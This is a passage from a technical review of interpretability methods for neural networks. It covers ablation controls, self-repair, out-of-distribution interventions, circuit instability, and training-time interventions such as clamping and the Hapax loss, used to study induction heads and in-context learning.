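Removing almost any component can harm a network, and some layers are more fragile than others. A drop in accuracy therefore means little until the researcher compares it with the drops caused by removing other components of the same kind.

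*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) tested whether a language model with 124 million weights could complete a pair of random tokens that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Removing six selected attention heads lowered accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, but removing random heads from the same layers also lowered it, to 10.6%. Removing any heads in those layers might therefore have produced roughly a third of the apparent effect.

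Controls also help show whether a network depends on a mechanism or merely has it. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained language models of 130 million to a billion parameters. In some runs, they added short strings of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, while keeping total compute equal. The added strings reliably strengthened induction heads but did not consistently improve performance on tasks with worked examples in the prompt. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on one of the two groups of tasks.

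The researchers then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This did more harm than removing matched random heads, and the models trained only on natural text had the largest relative loss. The runs with weaker induction scores therefore depended more on their top induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra strings spread induction over more heads. If so, removing a fixed 2% would leave more of the mechanism intact in the runs trained with those strings, and their smaller loss would not show that they used induction less.

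### Separating two correlated kinds of head

Random controls are not enough when two mechanisms overlap, as Yin and Steinhardt found with induction heads and function-vector heads. They identified function-vector heads by a form of denoising. They shuffled the answers in prompts with worked examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task. The head's function-vector score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

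In their first round of ablations, they removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, starting with those that scored highest for one mechanism. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, which on its own would have confirmed the older view that induction heads matter for these tasks. But the more heads they removed, the more the top-scoring heads for the two mechanisms overlapped.

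The second round of ablations spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. Induction heads in the larger models appeared as dispensable as random heads only in this round, while removing function-vector heads still seriously hurt performance. Ablation separated the two scores within each model, whereas separating such closely related scores across runs with partial correlations would take a large number of independently trained models.

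The result held whether the researchers replaced a head's output with its average, zero, or another head's output. They also tested accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison in three newly trained models. Function-vector heads again mattered more for tasks with worked examples, and induction heads mattered more for the gain in predicting later tokens of a text.

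The comparison somewhat favored function-vector heads, though, because a function-vector score already measures a head's effect on answers to tasks with worked examples, whereas an induction score measures only attention on random strings. Testing on new tasks does not remove that difference. Sparing the top function-vector heads also preserves any induction they perform, so the experiment is better evidence against the importance of the remaining induction heads than against the importance of induction as a process.

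### One task, different heads

Xu also trained a small language model with six seeds. The training text was simple stories mixed with passages that gave a secret code and asked for it later. To find the heads that retrieved the code, Xu measured how many directions each head's output took as the prompt changed. A head that does the same thing on every prompt scores close to 1. In seed 42, the scores of four first-layer heads rose from about 2 to above 20 as the network learned the task. In seed 271, the heads that stood out were in the last two of the eight layers.

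Xu then removed each seed's heads from both networks.

| Heads removed | Accuracy, seed 42 | Accuracy, seed 271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 53% |
| Seed 42's four heads (first layer) | 15% | 25% |
| Seed 271's four heads (last two layers) | 84% | 27% |
| Random heads in the last two layers | 84% | 52% |

Removing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered seed 42's accuracy by less than two percentage points, so it did not need those layers for this task. A metric computed on those layers would therefore measure part of the retrieval mechanism in seed 271 and something irrelevant to the task in seed 42.

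Seed 271 also lost accuracy without the four first-layer heads, so the reverse does not hold. Xu concludes that both networks use these heads. That would be a surprising coincidence, since head numbers are arbitrary in networks trained from scratch. The random control for seed 271 used heads only from the last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have hurt that network.

### When other components compensate

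Redundancy is the most familiar objection to ablation. In seed 42, removing the four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, or about 37 in total, while removing them together lowered it by 69.

In large models, some components also change what they do when another is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the model's preferred answer, and how much that score fell when they removed the layer. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should normally be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. In their detailed examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the removal, and some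 MLP layers that had been lowering the score lowered it less.

Compensation is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that removing individual heads from a billion-parameter model still changed its output slightly but noticeably. Removing a head and measuring the change over enough prompts can therefore show that a network uses the head, although the size of the change will understate how much the network relies on it.

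The obvious remedy is to remove heads in groups, but the researcher has to know which heads belong together. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), the five heads that standard tests identified as induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of a model's gain from repeated text. Removing the whole group of closely connected heads around them eliminated nearly all of the gain, even though the additional heads had almost no effect individually.

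*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find such backups. The researcher measures the effect of removing each head, first in the intact network and then after removing the heads already known to matter. Suppose that removing head Q has no effect in the intact network but lowers performance by 40 points once head P is gone. That difference identifies Q as a backup for P. The method recovered backup heads that earlier researchers had documented in GPT-2, and it worked in eight models from other families. Because it starts from known heads, it extends an account of a mechanism more easily than it discovers one.

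### States that the network never meets

Ablation may put a network in a state that no real prompt would produce, and its behavior there may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a network's natural states for some category fill a disk of radius 1 centered at the origin. A researcher takes the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). Both original states are natural, but the result, (1, 1), is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the disk.

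Such a state is harmless if the difference does not affect what later layers compute. But it can also activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, and that pathway might produce the answer the researcher expected.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the test set, so the researchers knew when a successful intervention depended on one. Common measures of how far an intervention had moved a network from its natural states detected these cases poorly. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", some measures did worse than chance, because the misleading interventions tended to stay closer to natural states than the sound ones did.

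In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons that were active outside their usual range, which is reassuring for the models in most of the studies described so far. The exception was a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen searched for ways to change its answer on a grammar task while avoiding the directions that carried the real signal, about 30% of the successes relied on out-of-range activity. Their detector is also poor at finding pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal, so the low figures do not rule those out.

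The search procedures in these tests optimize an intervention until it produces a chosen answer, so they have many chances to exploit a hidden pathway. Removing a fixed set of heads allows far fewer. The more likely error with removal is overstating a component's importance because the network breaks down in an unfamiliar state. Random controls offer some protection, and so does agreement between several kinds of ablation, which Yin and Steinhardt found.

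### Averages that hide opposite effects

Researchers usually report an ablation effect as an average over prompts and often over a group of heads. The average can be close to zero even when the individual effects are large.

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models prompts with four labeled pairs of numbers and asked for the label of a fifth. In one version, a pair is labeled A if its sum exceeds 7 and B otherwise. Wang found "writers", attention heads that support the right label, and "cancellers", heads that suppress it. The table shows how removing these heads from the 410-million-parameter model changed its preference for the right label, measured as the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

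| Heads removed | Change in preference for the right label (nats) |
|---|---|
| 8 writers | −0.25 |
| 6 cancellers | +0.29 |
| Both groups | 0.00 |

Removing all 14 heads together would have had no average effect, but removing only the cancellers raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. Wang assigned the heads to groups using one set of prompts and tested them on another, so chance selection is unlikely to explain the split. The roles also depend on the task, since heads that suppressed right answers about numbers helped the same model produce antonyms.

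An informal note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes a similar problem with prompts. A feature inside a network seemed important for working out who receives something in a sentence, but it was active for only one of the two orders in which the names could appear. The note recommends reporting the variance of an effect along with its mean, which would flag the problem but not identify the subgroups of prompts.

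An effect can also change with the difficulty of the test. When Xu removed four control heads from seed 42, accuracy on ordinary questions about the code stayed at about 85%, but accuracy on a harder version with longer gaps and distracting tokens rose from 22% to 34%.

### Circuits that change with the sample

Another difficulty is that methods that search for a whole circuit may find a different one each time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) calculated the exact effect of each connection in a small GPT-2 model on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For a popular method that approximates these effects to save computation, it was often larger than the mean.

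An average can be reliable even when results vary between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to 5% of the mean. But a circuit search also uses a cutoff to determine which connections to keep, and small errors can push many connections across it.

To test how much the circuit depends on the choice of prompts, Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts 100 times and repeated the search on each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56, which is what two circuits of 25 connections each would score if they shared 18. Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. In one model, two variants of the method produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.07.

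Bayat Makou and colleagues offer a partial reply. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, varying how common the words in the prompts were. They then tested each circuit on every kind of prompt. Connections found with one kind generally helped with the others too, even though the circuits had looked specialized for common or rare words. In the four larger models, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

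Different circuits can therefore be partial descriptions of one computation. If repeated searches of a network find different circuits, that weakens the claim that any one of them is the mechanism, but not necessarily the claim that the network uses the connections in it. The instability is a bigger problem for comparisons between runs. If the mechanism metric is the number of connections in a circuit, much of its variation may come from the search, and two seeds may appear to differ by no more than two searches of the same network do. Removing each seed's heads from the other seed's network, as Xu does, is a better test than comparing lists of heads.

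### Why some runs are more accurate

Even a perfect ablation does not explain why one run is more accurate than another. Suppose one run scores 90% and another 70% on a task where guessing gives 50%, and removing the induction heads reduces both to 50%. The heads appear to contribute 40 points in the first run and 20 in the second, but this does not establish that stronger induction caused the gap between the runs.

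But removing any component the task requires, such as the layer that converts tokens into vectors, would have the same result. For every such component, the ablation effect equals accuracy minus 50 points, so it correlates perfectly with accuracy across runs, regardless of why some runs did better than others.

Xu's two seeds show how hard the question is in practice. On the version of the task with longer gaps and distracting tokens, seed 271 reached 66% and seed 42 reached 33%. Xu links the better result to the broader set of heads in seed 271. However, seed 42 had scored 94% on that version early in training, when it already depended on the same four first-layer heads, so the narrow circuit evidently did not prevent high accuracy at first. By step 4,000 its score had fallen to 22%. Ablation identified the heads that the network needed at both points, but it could not show what had changed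 in between.

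## The case for intervening during training

Ablating a trained network cannot show what it had to learn to gain an ability, so some researchers hold that claims about what drives learning need to be tested by experiments during training. They change the mechanism, or the pressure to learn it, while the network trains, and check whether the ability changes too.

### Class selectivity

This argument is older than the work on induction heads. In image classifiers, many units respond strongly to one class of image, such as dogs, and weakly to the others. Researchers often took this class selectivity as a clue to what a unit does. One common index is

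selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A unit whose activity averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5.

Early studies disagreed about whether selectivity helps a network. In 2018, Morcos and others reported that networks with more selective units generalized no better, and sometimes worse. Amjad and others reached a similar conclusion when they removed single units, but selectivity seemed to help when they removed many units cumulatively. Zhou and others found that removing a selective unit hurt accuracy on particular classes, but gains on other classes could leave overall accuracy unchanged.

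Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, suggested that single-unit ablation might explain the disagreement. Redundancy can hide the effect of removing one unit, and even a clear effect can't show whether networks need to learn selectivity in the first place. They therefore put selectivity into the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = usual classification loss − α × average selectivity

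A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 seeds at each value.

In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Penalizing selectivity with α at −1 reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. At −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training. More negative values lowered accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, penalizing selectivity could reduce it by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%.

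A network might keep the same selectivity under the penalty by spreading it over combinations of units. To check, the researchers searched for the most selective combinations and found that the maximum selectivity also fell as the penalty grew.

These results show that networks can do without most of the selectivity they normally learn. They are weaker evidence that selectivity itself does harm, because a penalty strong enough to reshape every unit can affect accuracy in other ways. The negative correlation in the 2018 work matched the direction of the effect in ResNet18. But a correlation across naturally trained networks could not have shown that accuracy rises, levels off and then falls as selectivity decreases, because those networks never reach such low selectivity.

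### Supplying part of a circuit

Selectivity is an average over a whole network, but an induction circuit has several steps that depend on one another. Singh and colleagues wanted to know which steps delay its formation. They trained two-layer networks with eight heads per layer on the "A 0 B 1 A" task, using 50 image classes.

They first studied the finished network, where the strongest second-layer head could do nearly the whole task alone, yet removing it lowered accuracy only a little. When they left only one second-layer head active, accuracy closely tracked that head's induction strength, and this held across five seeds. However, each of the 40 data points is a head, so the correlation shows that stronger heads can do more of the task alone, not that training runs with stronger induction are more accurate.

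To explain why the ability appears so abruptly, they used a toy model with three vectors, **a**, **b** and **c**. Training adjusts the vectors until their products match the products of three target vectors:

loss = ½ Σ (a*ᵢ b*ⱼ c*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

where the stars mark the targets and the sum runs over all combinations of entries. A version with single numbers is enough to show what happens. Suppose that every target is 1 and that a, b and c all start at 0.1. The push on a is (1 − abc) × bc, which is 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. It is tiny because improving a hardly helps while b and c are poor, and the same goes for the other two. The loss therefore stays on a plateau until all three have crept upward, and then drops quickly.

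If the researcher fixes c at 1 throughout training, the push on a rises to about 0.1, so the plateau is shorter. If the researcher also fixes b at 1, the push starts at 0.9 and shrinks steadily as a approaches its target, so the loss follows a smooth curve with no plateau. A smooth curve under these conditions is a sign that the remaining part has no interacting parts of its own.

Singh and colleagues call this fixing of values during training "clamping". They applied it to the steps of an induction circuit in a network with one active second-layer head. To clamp the matching step, for example, they forced the head to put all its attention on the correct label. To clamp the copying step, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the network's scores for those answers.

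| What the researchers supplied | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop |
| Attention to the previous token | All other steps | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting less than half as long |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
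| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smoothly |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

They concluded that the previous-token, matching and copying steps are three interacting subcircuits. Earlier accounts focused on the first two because copying seemed easy.

The division also explained why different changes to the data delay learning. Adding image classes delayed the matching subcircuit but not copying, while adding labels greatly delayed copying but not matching. When the researchers supplied only the previous-token step, both changes delayed learning, so the two causes looked alike. A correlation between data diversity and when induction heads appear would also combine these causes. The effects of the data changes held in most of the five seeds, although 15 labels sometimes took no longer to learn than 10.

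### Tracking a mechanism and clamping it

It takes less compute to save snapshots of an ordinary run and follow a "progress measure", a number that indicates how far some part of the mechanism has developed. Such a measure can include an ablation or other intervention at every snapshot. Singh and colleagues argue that it still provides only correlational evidence about learning, because the part it tracks may not influence how the rest of the network learns.

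In the toy model, a researcher could measure how good a is at each snapshot by setting b and c to their targets and recording the loss. But a has been learning alongside a poor b and c, so this loss also shows a plateau and a sudden drop. Clamping b and c from the start changes how a learns, and its curve becomes smooth. The same thing happened in the transformer. Progress measures correctly indicated that copying was quicker to learn than all the steps except previous-token attention combined. But both measures changed abruptly, which hid that copying has no interacting parts.

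Progress measures need only saved snapshots, while clamping requires the training data and takes about three times as much compute per step. But clamped networks can learn in far fewer steps, which may offset the extra compute.

Clamping can also produce odd results because it creates networks that ordinary training would not. In one test, the researchers fixed one head's induction strength at various levels and left the other heads free. With a strength of 1 the loss fell smoothly, and with a strength of 0 the usual plateau returned. With a strength of −1, where the head attended only to the wrong label, the loss fell smoothly again because the network had learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. Learning was fast at both ends of the scale and slow in the middle. Across runs spaced evenly over that range, the Pearson correlation between induction strength and learning speed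 could be close to zero, even though the researchers had set the strength themselves.

Adding more of a helpful mechanism can also slow learning. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token made little difference, but forcing all eight severely slowed learning. The researchers suspect that some first-layer heads normally help with copying. When they supplied a finished first layer from another run, the second layer learned much faster if the finished layer came from the same seed, because each seed stores the information in a different form. This complicates any attempt to move one run's internals into another, including representation distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's internal activity.

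### Discouraging copying in a language model

Clamping requires knowing the correct output of each step, which is rarely possible in a language model. Şahin and colleagues first tried to suppress induction heads by adding their average prefix-matching score to the training loss as a penalty. When they measured the score on random strings, the model stopped using the pattern on those strings but kept using it on ordinary text. When they measured it on the training text, the score fell everywhere. The model could still repeat random strings, however, because its heads had learned to attend to a neighboring position and read the same information from there. A researcher relying on the score would have wrongly concluded that the mechanism was gone.

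Resetting the weights of every head that scored above 0.3 didn't suppress induction heads either. A model with 160 million weights ended up with about three times as many as usual.

They therefore changed the incentive to copy, using a method they named Hapax after the Greek term for a word that occurs only once. When a pair of tokens reappears in the text, Hapax excludes the second token from the loss. For example, once "Mr Dursley" has appeared, the model's prediction of "Dursley" after a later "Mr" does not count toward the loss. The repeated tokens remain in the model's input. The rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

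Hapax penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it. Suppose "Mr Potter" later appears in the text for the first time. "Potter" still counts toward the loss, and an induction head would have predicted "Dursley". Copying what followed the current token earlier gives the wrong answer at every token that still counts. This penalty probably helps explain why six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the correct token less likely.

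The method reduced copying, as intended. After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model with a billion weights continued a repeated random string 93.7% of the time, against 13.3% for the Hapax model. By the end of training, at almost 20,000 steps, the reduction was 66%, so some copying had returned. To test whether the smaller number of counted tokens was responsible, the researchers trained a third model with just as many tokens excluded at random. It scored 93.5% after 5,000 steps, which rules out that explanation for the early loss of copying. They didn't train this control to the end, so the explanation remains untested for the final results.

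Those results concern the 34 tasks that Şahin and colleagues call "abstractive", meaning that a model generally cannot copy the answer from the prompt. But each prompt gives five worked examples, and some tasks have so few possible answers that an example may contain the right one. The researchers therefore also ran a version that excluded any example with that answer.

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary, 1 billion weights | Hapax, 1 billion | Ordinary, 2.8 billion | Hapax, 2.8 billion |
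|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| Right answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 18.4% | 30.3% |

In the second row, the right answer is missing from the examples, so copying an answer from them is always wrong. The test therefore penalizes the ordinary model for copying, which Hapax suppresses, and the row doesn't show that Hapax models are much better at abstract tasks. When judging whether a text was positive or negative, the ordinary billion-weight model fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. The standard prompts have the opposite bias, because they let a model succeed by copying.

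Translation and word-form tasks give a fairer comparison because their answers vary so much that excluding the right one changes almost nothing. On those 12 tasks, the billion-parameter Hapax model averaged about 17% accuracy and the ordinary one about 13%. The Hapax model still developed function-vector heads and relied on them. These results count against the idea that networks need the usual burst of induction heads before they can learn such tasks.

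The evidence has gaps. The main comparison uses one seed per method, and its error margins of about half a percentage point account for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between seeds. Runs with two more seeds, on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, showed similar patterns. Accuracy was also low, particularly for translation, where neither billion-parameter model averaged more than about 6%.

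A stricter version of Hapax is harder to interpret. It also excluded tokens that only resembled a repeated pair, which removed 52.5% of the training tokens and reduced copying by 89%. Accuracy on the standard prompts fell to 10.9%. It may have fallen because the remaining induction was important, or because the model lost too much useful training. Şahin and colleagues consider this version a stress test because of the second possibility. Excluding 52.5% of tokens at random for a full run would help separate the two explanations.

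### Adding practice at copying

Sabry and Belz tried the opposite intervention by adding copied strings to the training text. Each string was 20 random tokens followed by a copy of them. At first, half of the natural texts had a string before them, and this share declined to zero by the end of training. Other runs used reversed copies or a mixture of both kinds. Each condition had three seeds.

The two smaller models, with 130 million and 500 million weights, developed induction heads in earlier layers when their training included copying practice. Their accuracy on tasks with worked examples was about the same as without the practice, so more of this mechanism did not produce a corresponding gain in performance.

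The billion-weight results illustrate that point less well. The model trained only on natural text did clearly best on simple tasks such as choosing or capitalizing words, but its induction heads also peaked earlier and higher. Twelve of its highest-scoring heads had positive induction scores, compared with six in the model also trained on forward copying. At this size, better performance and more induction went together, although the extra training produced neither.

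The table gives the ablation results behind the researchers' claim that the natural-text models relied more on their top induction heads. Each figure is the change from the intact model's average accuracy on the simple tasks after the researchers removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer or the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Weights | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | Forward copying added: induction heads | Forward copying added: random heads |
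|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The natural-text model lost the most accuracy at every size, but the comparison is noisy, since one random removal raised accuracy by 17%. Subtracting the effect of random removal reverses the order at 500 million weights, where the natural-text model's loss becomes 10.4 points and that of the model with copying practice becomes 14.1. The case for greater reliance in the natural-text models is therefore reasonable at two of the three sizes.

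### Finding the training data behind induction heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, seem to reach a different conclusion. They found that induction heads and in-context learning rise and fall together when researchers change the training data, which they describe as direct causal evidence of a link between the two.

Their method first estimates how much each piece of training text strengthens a particular head. For a sample z, the estimate is

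influence of z = −(gradient of the head's score) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z)

A gradient lists how a quantity changes as each weight increases. Training on z moves the weights against the gradient of its loss. If that movement raises the head's score, the influence is positive. H describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse corrects for some directions in the weights being easier to move in than others. Suppose a head has only two weights, the gradient of its score is (2, 1), the gradient of the loss on z is (−0.3, 0.1), and the curvature is 1 in every direction. The influence is then −(2 × −0.3 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.5, so training on z should raise the head's score.

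Chen and colleagues applied this to the period when induction heads form in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. The most influential samples were full of repetition and included XML and LaTeX files, program code, database entries, and strings of gibberish. The researchers then retrained the models with these samples excluded or duplicated. For the smallest model, they selected 100,000 of about a million samples.

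Excluding the selected samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Excluding or repeating random samples had almost no effect. These experiments show that the selected samples promote induction heads, which the influence estimates alone could not establish.

The text affected how fast the heads formed more than their final scores. Models trained with samples excluded or repeated eventually reached similar head scores. Influential samples were spread evenly over training, and heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples during the critical period. A correlation across finished runs could easily fail to show the role of this text, since by then the head scores would hardly differ.

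The models gained less from context when Chen and colleagues suppressed the induction heads, and more when they strengthened them. They conclude that the formation of induction heads governs in-context learning, but acknowledge that some hidden factor might affect both.

### Side effects of changing the data

An obvious candidate for such a factor is that repetitive text trains every part of the network to handle repetition, including any copying mechanism that the induction score doesn't measure. The researchers controlled the data, so the experiment shows that the data affects both the heads and in-context learning. It doesn't show how much of the effect on in-context learning passes through the heads. Using the change in data as an instrument would require assuming that all of it does.

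Chen and colleagues have some evidence that their selection is specific. Samples chosen for one induction head also influenced other induction heads, but had roughly a tenth as much influence on other kinds of heads. Yet the calculation covers only the weights of the chosen head. The researchers note that a sample can also act indirectly, for example by strengthening a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Random samples are a rather weak control for these indirect effects because they contain less repetition. A stronger control would use samples with as much repetition as the chosen ones but little estimated influence on induction heads.

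Every data intervention described here has this difficulty to some degree. After 5,000 steps, the Hapax model's prediction error on ordinary text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the model with random exclusions. The large gap is partly intended, since ordinary text contains so much that a model can copy, but it means the Hapax model differs from the ordinary one in much more than a few heads.

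The strings that Sabry and Belz added also replaced some natural text. At a billion weights, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 14.9 with the strings and 14.1 without them. It was also 14.9 with reversed strings, although the models barely learned to copy backward. The increase therefore probably came from losing natural text or from the random tokens themselves, and it could have hidden a small benefit from stronger induction.

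Chen and colleagues checked for such damage after duplicating influential samples, and found almost no change in general language modeling or factual recall. This makes broad damage unlikely, but mechanisms other than induction heads may also have changed.

### Which kind of in-context learning?

The studies measured different things, so side effects may not be the main reason they appear to conflict. Chen and colleagues compared the prediction error on the 500th token of a Wikipedia text with the average error over the first 50 tokens. This score is similar to the one Olsson and colleagues used when they first saw in-context learning appear alongside induction heads. Sabry and Belz measured accuracy on tasks with worked examples, and Şahin and colleagues measured both.

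| Change in training | Induction heads | Score based on prediction error | Tasks with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude influential samples | Weaker or later | Worse | Not measured |
| Repeat influential samples | Earlier | Better | Not measured |
| Hapax | Fewer and weaker | Much worse | Worse where copying helps, otherwise similar or better |
| Add copied strings | Stronger in the smaller models | Not measured | No consistent change |

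In the two extra seeds that Şahin and colleagues trained, the ordinary models' advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th rose to 0.45 nats by step 1,600 and then settled at about 0.42. In the Hapax models, this advantage stayed close to zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning they predicted the later token worse. On the abstractive tasks, with the right answer excluded from the examples, both kinds of model had accuracy below 3% until step 3,000 and then improved at about the same time. The sudden rise in the ordinary models' advantage therefore came well before they could do the tasks, and the Hapax models learned to do them without that rise.

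Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only texts in which copying could not have predicted either token. The ordinary model's sudden rise disappeared, and the Hapax model did at least as well as the ordinary one. This is strong evidence that the usual score mostly reflects copying. That conclusion also fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that, in their larger models, ablating induction heads damaged the usual score more than ablating function-vector heads did.

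Most of the conflict disappears when predicting repeated text is separated from learning a new task from examples. Chen and colleagues' experiments support the claim that text that promotes induction heads also teaches models to predict repeated text. They provide little evidence about learning new tasks, for which the Hapax results are more relevant.

Model size is another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues' largest retrained model had 160 million weights, and in small models, induction heads might matter more for tasks with worked examples. Sabry and Belz's 130-million-weight models are some evidence against this, because stronger induction did not improve their accuracy on such tasks. A direct test would recalculate the score for Chen and colleagues' retrained models using only tokens that copying cannot predict. If the score still rose and fell with the induction heads, the link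 would extend beyond copying. Testing those models on abstractive tasks would be less informative, because even models with a billion weights could hardly do them so early in training.

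## Moving a good run's representation into a poor run

Changing the training data or the loss can show what a mechanism contributes, but it doesn't explain why one run turns out better than another trained the same way. To investigate this, Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 networks that differed only in seed, looked for measurements that would predict which ones could learn a new task well, and then copied the suspected cause from good runs into poor ones.

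### A world of 5,175 cities

The networks learned about a simplified world based on the one in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026). It contains 5,075 real cities and 100 invented ones, each named by an arbitrary code. The training text consists of seven types of geometric statement, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. The text never gives the cities' coordinates, so a network has to infer where they are, as a person might reconstruct a map from a table of distances.

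Yang and Park defined a network's representation of a city as the network's activity after the fifth of its six layers. Plots of this activity look like maps, and the maps differ markedly between seeds.

After this pretraining, they fine-tuned each network (trained it further) on a new task. Given four cities, the network had to compute the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. An answer within 10° counted as correct. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, but the test mixed the two regions. A network whose two regional maps don't line up can therefore learn the task within each region and still fail the test.

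Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.06 on the test, and always answering with the most common angle gives 0.10. Networks trained without any statement that included both regions scored at most 0.20, so Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization.

The final pretraining losses of all 278 runs fell within a 5% band, but their test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 runs reached 0.30, the level Yang and Park call good, and 216 did not exceed 0.205. Median accuracy within the regions was 0.89, which gave little indication that most runs would have low test accuracy.

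When the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each, the pretraining seed explained 74% of the variation in scores, so chance during fine-tuning accounts for only a small part of the spread. Small differences in loss don't explain it, since scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45 when the researchers fine-tuned 266 of the networks from the point where each first reached the same loss.

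Initial weights alone also didn't explain why some runs did well. Yang and Park took ten seeds and trained every combination of one seed's initial weights with another's data order. A seed's original score didn't predict how well its weights performed with other data orders, or how well its data order performed with other weights. This suggests that initial weights and data order act together, though each combination had only one run.

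### When a moderate correlation fails at selection

Across 278 independent runs, pretraining loss correlated with test accuracy at −0.41 (95% interval −0.50 to −0.31), so runs with lower loss tended to generalize better. But the 27 runs with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 good runs, and a random selection of 27 would include one or two.

Taylor and Russell's (1939) study of hiring tests, *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, helps explain why. It calculates how many suitable people an employer would hire at different correlations between test score and job performance. If 5% of candidates are suitable and the employer hires the top-scoring tenth on a test that correlates 0.40 with performance, only 16% of those hired will be suitable. That is about three times the base rate, but most of the people hired are still unsuitable.

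Yang and Park also tried a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity. Before any fine-tuning, they gave each pretrained network questions from the new task and fitted the probe to predict the correct angle from the activity at the point where the answer should begin. The last column of the table shows the result of the Taylor and Russell calculation for each metric.

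| Metric | r with test accuracy | Good runs in the best tenth | Number expected from r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | −0.41 | 2 of 27 | About 4 |
| Linear probe | 0.32 | 7 of 27 | 3 or 4 |
| Geometric summaries of the representation | Between −0.16 and 0.16 | 2 or 3 | Up to 2 |

The probe correlates less strongly with accuracy than loss does, but it identified more of the good runs. This can happen because r depends on all 278 runs, including the 263 that nobody would choose. A metric that separates poor runs from middling ones can have a moderate r without helping to identify the best. The expected numbers also assume that both quantities are normally distributed, which is doubtful when so many runs are near the floor.

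With only 15 good runs, the comparison is uncertain. If the true success rate among low-loss runs were 16%, we would see two or fewer good ones about one time in six. The 95% interval for the difference in success rate between the probe and loss runs is −0.04 to 0.41, so the probe's advantage could be due to chance.

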